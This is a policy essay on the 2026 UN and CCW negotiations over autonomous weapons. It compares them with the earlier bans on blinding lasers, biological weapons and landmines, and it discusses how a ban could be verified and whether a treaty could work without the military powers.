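In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. No state can veto the committee's resolutions, but they aren't binding.

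Earlier resolutions on the same subject also won large majorities there, with 164 votes in 2023 (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The opposition has changed more. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 but voted against in 2026, as did the United States, which had neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained.

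The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by objecting to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. On 20 November an unnamed diplomat said only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026), which identifies Russia as the main obstacle.

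The parties reached a compromise shortly before five the next morning. The expert group will continue in 2027 and 2028, developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol (A News reports these terms). The group must work by consensus, so any party can block the result too. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". English accounts give the agreed verb as "develop" or "elaborate".

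Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The mandate is a real step beyond the old one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument, but it misses the UN secretary-general's goal of a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said states had missed an opportunity, much as it had after the previous Review Conference (ICRC, 2021).

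### What governments and campaigners want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions. It agreed that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. If each state decides what counts as control, no state can say that another has broken the rule. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons can make war less harmful, which is close to Arkin's argument.

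The United States also opposes binding rules, and Reuters reports that it and Russia prefer national guidelines. But the Americans have been more cooperative than the Russians. They praised the September text for explaining why complying with the law requires control and human judgment. They also asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they follow the law. In October they proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

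The ICRC wants outright bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and on those designed or used to attack people directly. In a working paper for the experts, the ICRC (2026) says the remaining autonomous weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. It wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference. Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year mandate in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, which also accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. The campaigners counted 70 parties to the CCW that supported negotiations in September, and more than 95 countries that supported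 a treaty during the conference.

Other military powers are harder to place. Antena 3 lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one, although China had abstained in New York a month earlier. It lists France among those opposed to binding law, but France's delegate said in September that the new mandate could be for negotiations and that France would work toward whatever could win consensus. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

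### Blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. In the early 1990s the United States was developing several lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. That October the parties adopted a protocol that bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban has largely held, though it has no inspectors.

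The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up very little. Smoke or fog can stop a laser, and a soldier close enough to blind can usually be shot instead. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, because the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause incidentally. Many people also find deliberate blinding more horrible than shooting, and generals did not want thousands of their own soldiers to come home blind. Eye specialists helped the ICRC explain what the injuries would be like. Laser engineers did not refuse in large numbers, and the ban could pass without their refusal because the Pentagon changed its policy in 1995.

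The laser protocol depends on what the designer meant the weapon to do, whereas the CCW experts characterized autonomous weapons by what they can do. A rule based on capability is harder to escape by calling a weapon something else, but it also covers many machines that armies already own and want to keep.

### Biological weapons

Opposition from scientists had more influence on biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued to American officials in the 1960s that germ weapons would do little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Germs also act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 states agreed a convention that bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

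The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many of them at institutes that appeared civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist described the programme to the British after defecting in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

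The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention provides no routine inspections. States tried to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Stigma gave the Soviet government a strong reason to hide its programme but did not stop it, and the government found all the willing scientists it needed. Matthew Meselson helped to end the American programme by persuading the US government.

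### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines are a simple kind of autonomous weapon, since nobody approves each explosion. In 1996 parties to the CCW could agree only on modest limits, so Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW. They signed it in Ottawa 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but more than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

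Mines stay in the ground for decades, so journalists could photograph them and the children they had maimed. Surgeons, mine clearers and survivors led the campaign to ban mines, and refusals by weapons engineers played no important part. The evidence also made violations hard to hide once a state had laid mines, although a stockpile would be easier to conceal.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they wanted every means of slowing an attack across their long borders, and Russia had never joined the treaty. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, because a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Stigma and easy detection were not enough to keep these countries in the treaty once they felt threatened and no longer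 thought they could manage without mines.

The mine ban also has an exception for mines that a soldier sets off by remote command, while it forbids those that explode when a person touches them. This distinction resembles the one between a permitted drone and a forbidden one. Some mines work either way, depending on whether someone attaches a firing cable or a tripwire.

### How autonomous weapons compare

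A ban on all autonomous weapons would deprive armed forces of much more than the ban on blinding lasers did, including the Phalanx and drones that can attack despite jamming. Countries near Russia would probably value such drones at least as highly as mines. A narrower ban on using autonomous weapons in towns has a better chance, because autonomy is less useful there. A drone is likely to confuse civilians with fighters, and an army often has time to ask a person.

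Autonomous weapons carry some stigma, but less than biological weapons did. Campaigners have made "killer robot" a familiar insult, yet governments openly buy armed drones and show them at parades. Researchers have opposed autonomous weapons more publicly than laser engineers opposed laser weapons, notably in the 2015 letter, which asked for a ban. In the earlier cases, though, specialists mattered when they helped to persuade governments, so researchers may achieve more by advising states than by threatening to stop work.

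The hardest part of restraining autonomous weapons would be detecting violations. An inspector can see a drone's camera, radio and explosive, but not whether its software will wait for a person's approval. Even if the army shows her the code, it can install another version after she leaves. A digital fingerprint could confirm that a drone is running the code she examined, but only on drones the army lets her test. Armies also have good reason to refuse such inspections, since an enemy who learns how a drone recognises a tank can learn how to fool it. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data.

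Cheating would also be quick. An army that kept 10,000 approved drones could turn them into banned weapons with one update, whereas an army that had destroyed its mines would have to manufacture new ones. That speed makes a treaty fragile, but it limits what an army would gain by cheating, because a rival with similar drones could respond within days. But to respond that fast, each army would have to keep a tested version of the banned software ready, and after years of such preparation, a war might end the restraint within a week.

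### What inspectors could check instead

One proposal is to make weapons record who approved each attack and what that person saw. Investigators could then check a random sample. If 2 per cent of a large number of attacks lacked approval, a sample of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if the records are accurate and complete. An army could leave out unlawful attacks or add approvals afterwards. Even a genuine record might show only that an officer clicked a button every four seconds. Such records would be most useful to a government that wants to control its own forces, and much less useful for convincing an enemy that those forces are restrained.

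Limits on targets could be easier to check where they depend on hardware. A version of the radar-hunting Harpy that has no camera could not be reprogrammed to hunt pedestrians. The ICRC's rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. This would exclude a house or lorry that becomes a lawful target only because soldiers are using it, and so remove many of the judgements machines are worst at. But most drones find tanks with an ordinary camera, which can also find people. The limit on these drones is a list of targets in software, and inspectors would still face the difficulty of verifying it.

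A ban on attacking people would be easy for everyone to understand. Armies could keep the Phalanx and weapons against ships, radars and tanks, so they would give up less than under a complete ban, and the prohibited weapons might provoke the same disgust as mines did. The ban's wording would need care, because a drone that dives into a tank also kills the crew, and after a drone hits a man on a motorcycle, investigators may be unable to tell whether it was aiming at the man or the machine. In Ukraine, small drones are often used to hunt individual soldiers, so an army short of infantry would be giving up something it values.

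The ICRC's other proposed ban, on unpredictable weapons, would require states to agree on how much testing is enough and under what conditions. They seem far from agreeing, having just deleted the word "predictability" from a non-binding text.

In a war, investigators can examine the software in captured drones, question prisoners and check whether drones attacked after losing contact with their operators. None of this is conclusive, because an operator may have marked the target before the signal failed, but a pattern might emerge over hundreds of attacks. That evidence would come only after people had died, much as outsiders got an early sign of the Soviet programme from the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

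### A treaty without the military powers

States that tire of the CCW could go to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by majority vote a few days later. Some governments banned cluster munitions in 2008 through a separate process, as they had with mines. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against leaving the CCW, because rival forums could deepen the divisions between states.

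A treaty outside the CCW would probably not include Russia, the United States or Israel, so it would not directly bind several of the countries most able to build these weapons. It could still affect their suppliers. If members agreed not to make or export parts for banned weapons, a camera or chip maker in a member country would have to ask what its customers were building.

Such a treaty could also help designers who want to refuse. The mine ban requires its members to punish violations at home, and a similar rule would make it a crime for an engineer in a member country to write the forbidden software. She could turn down the work without wondering whether her competitors would do the same, since the law would apply to all of them. The rule would help her only if it covered development as well as use, but the experts removed their references to design and development in September.
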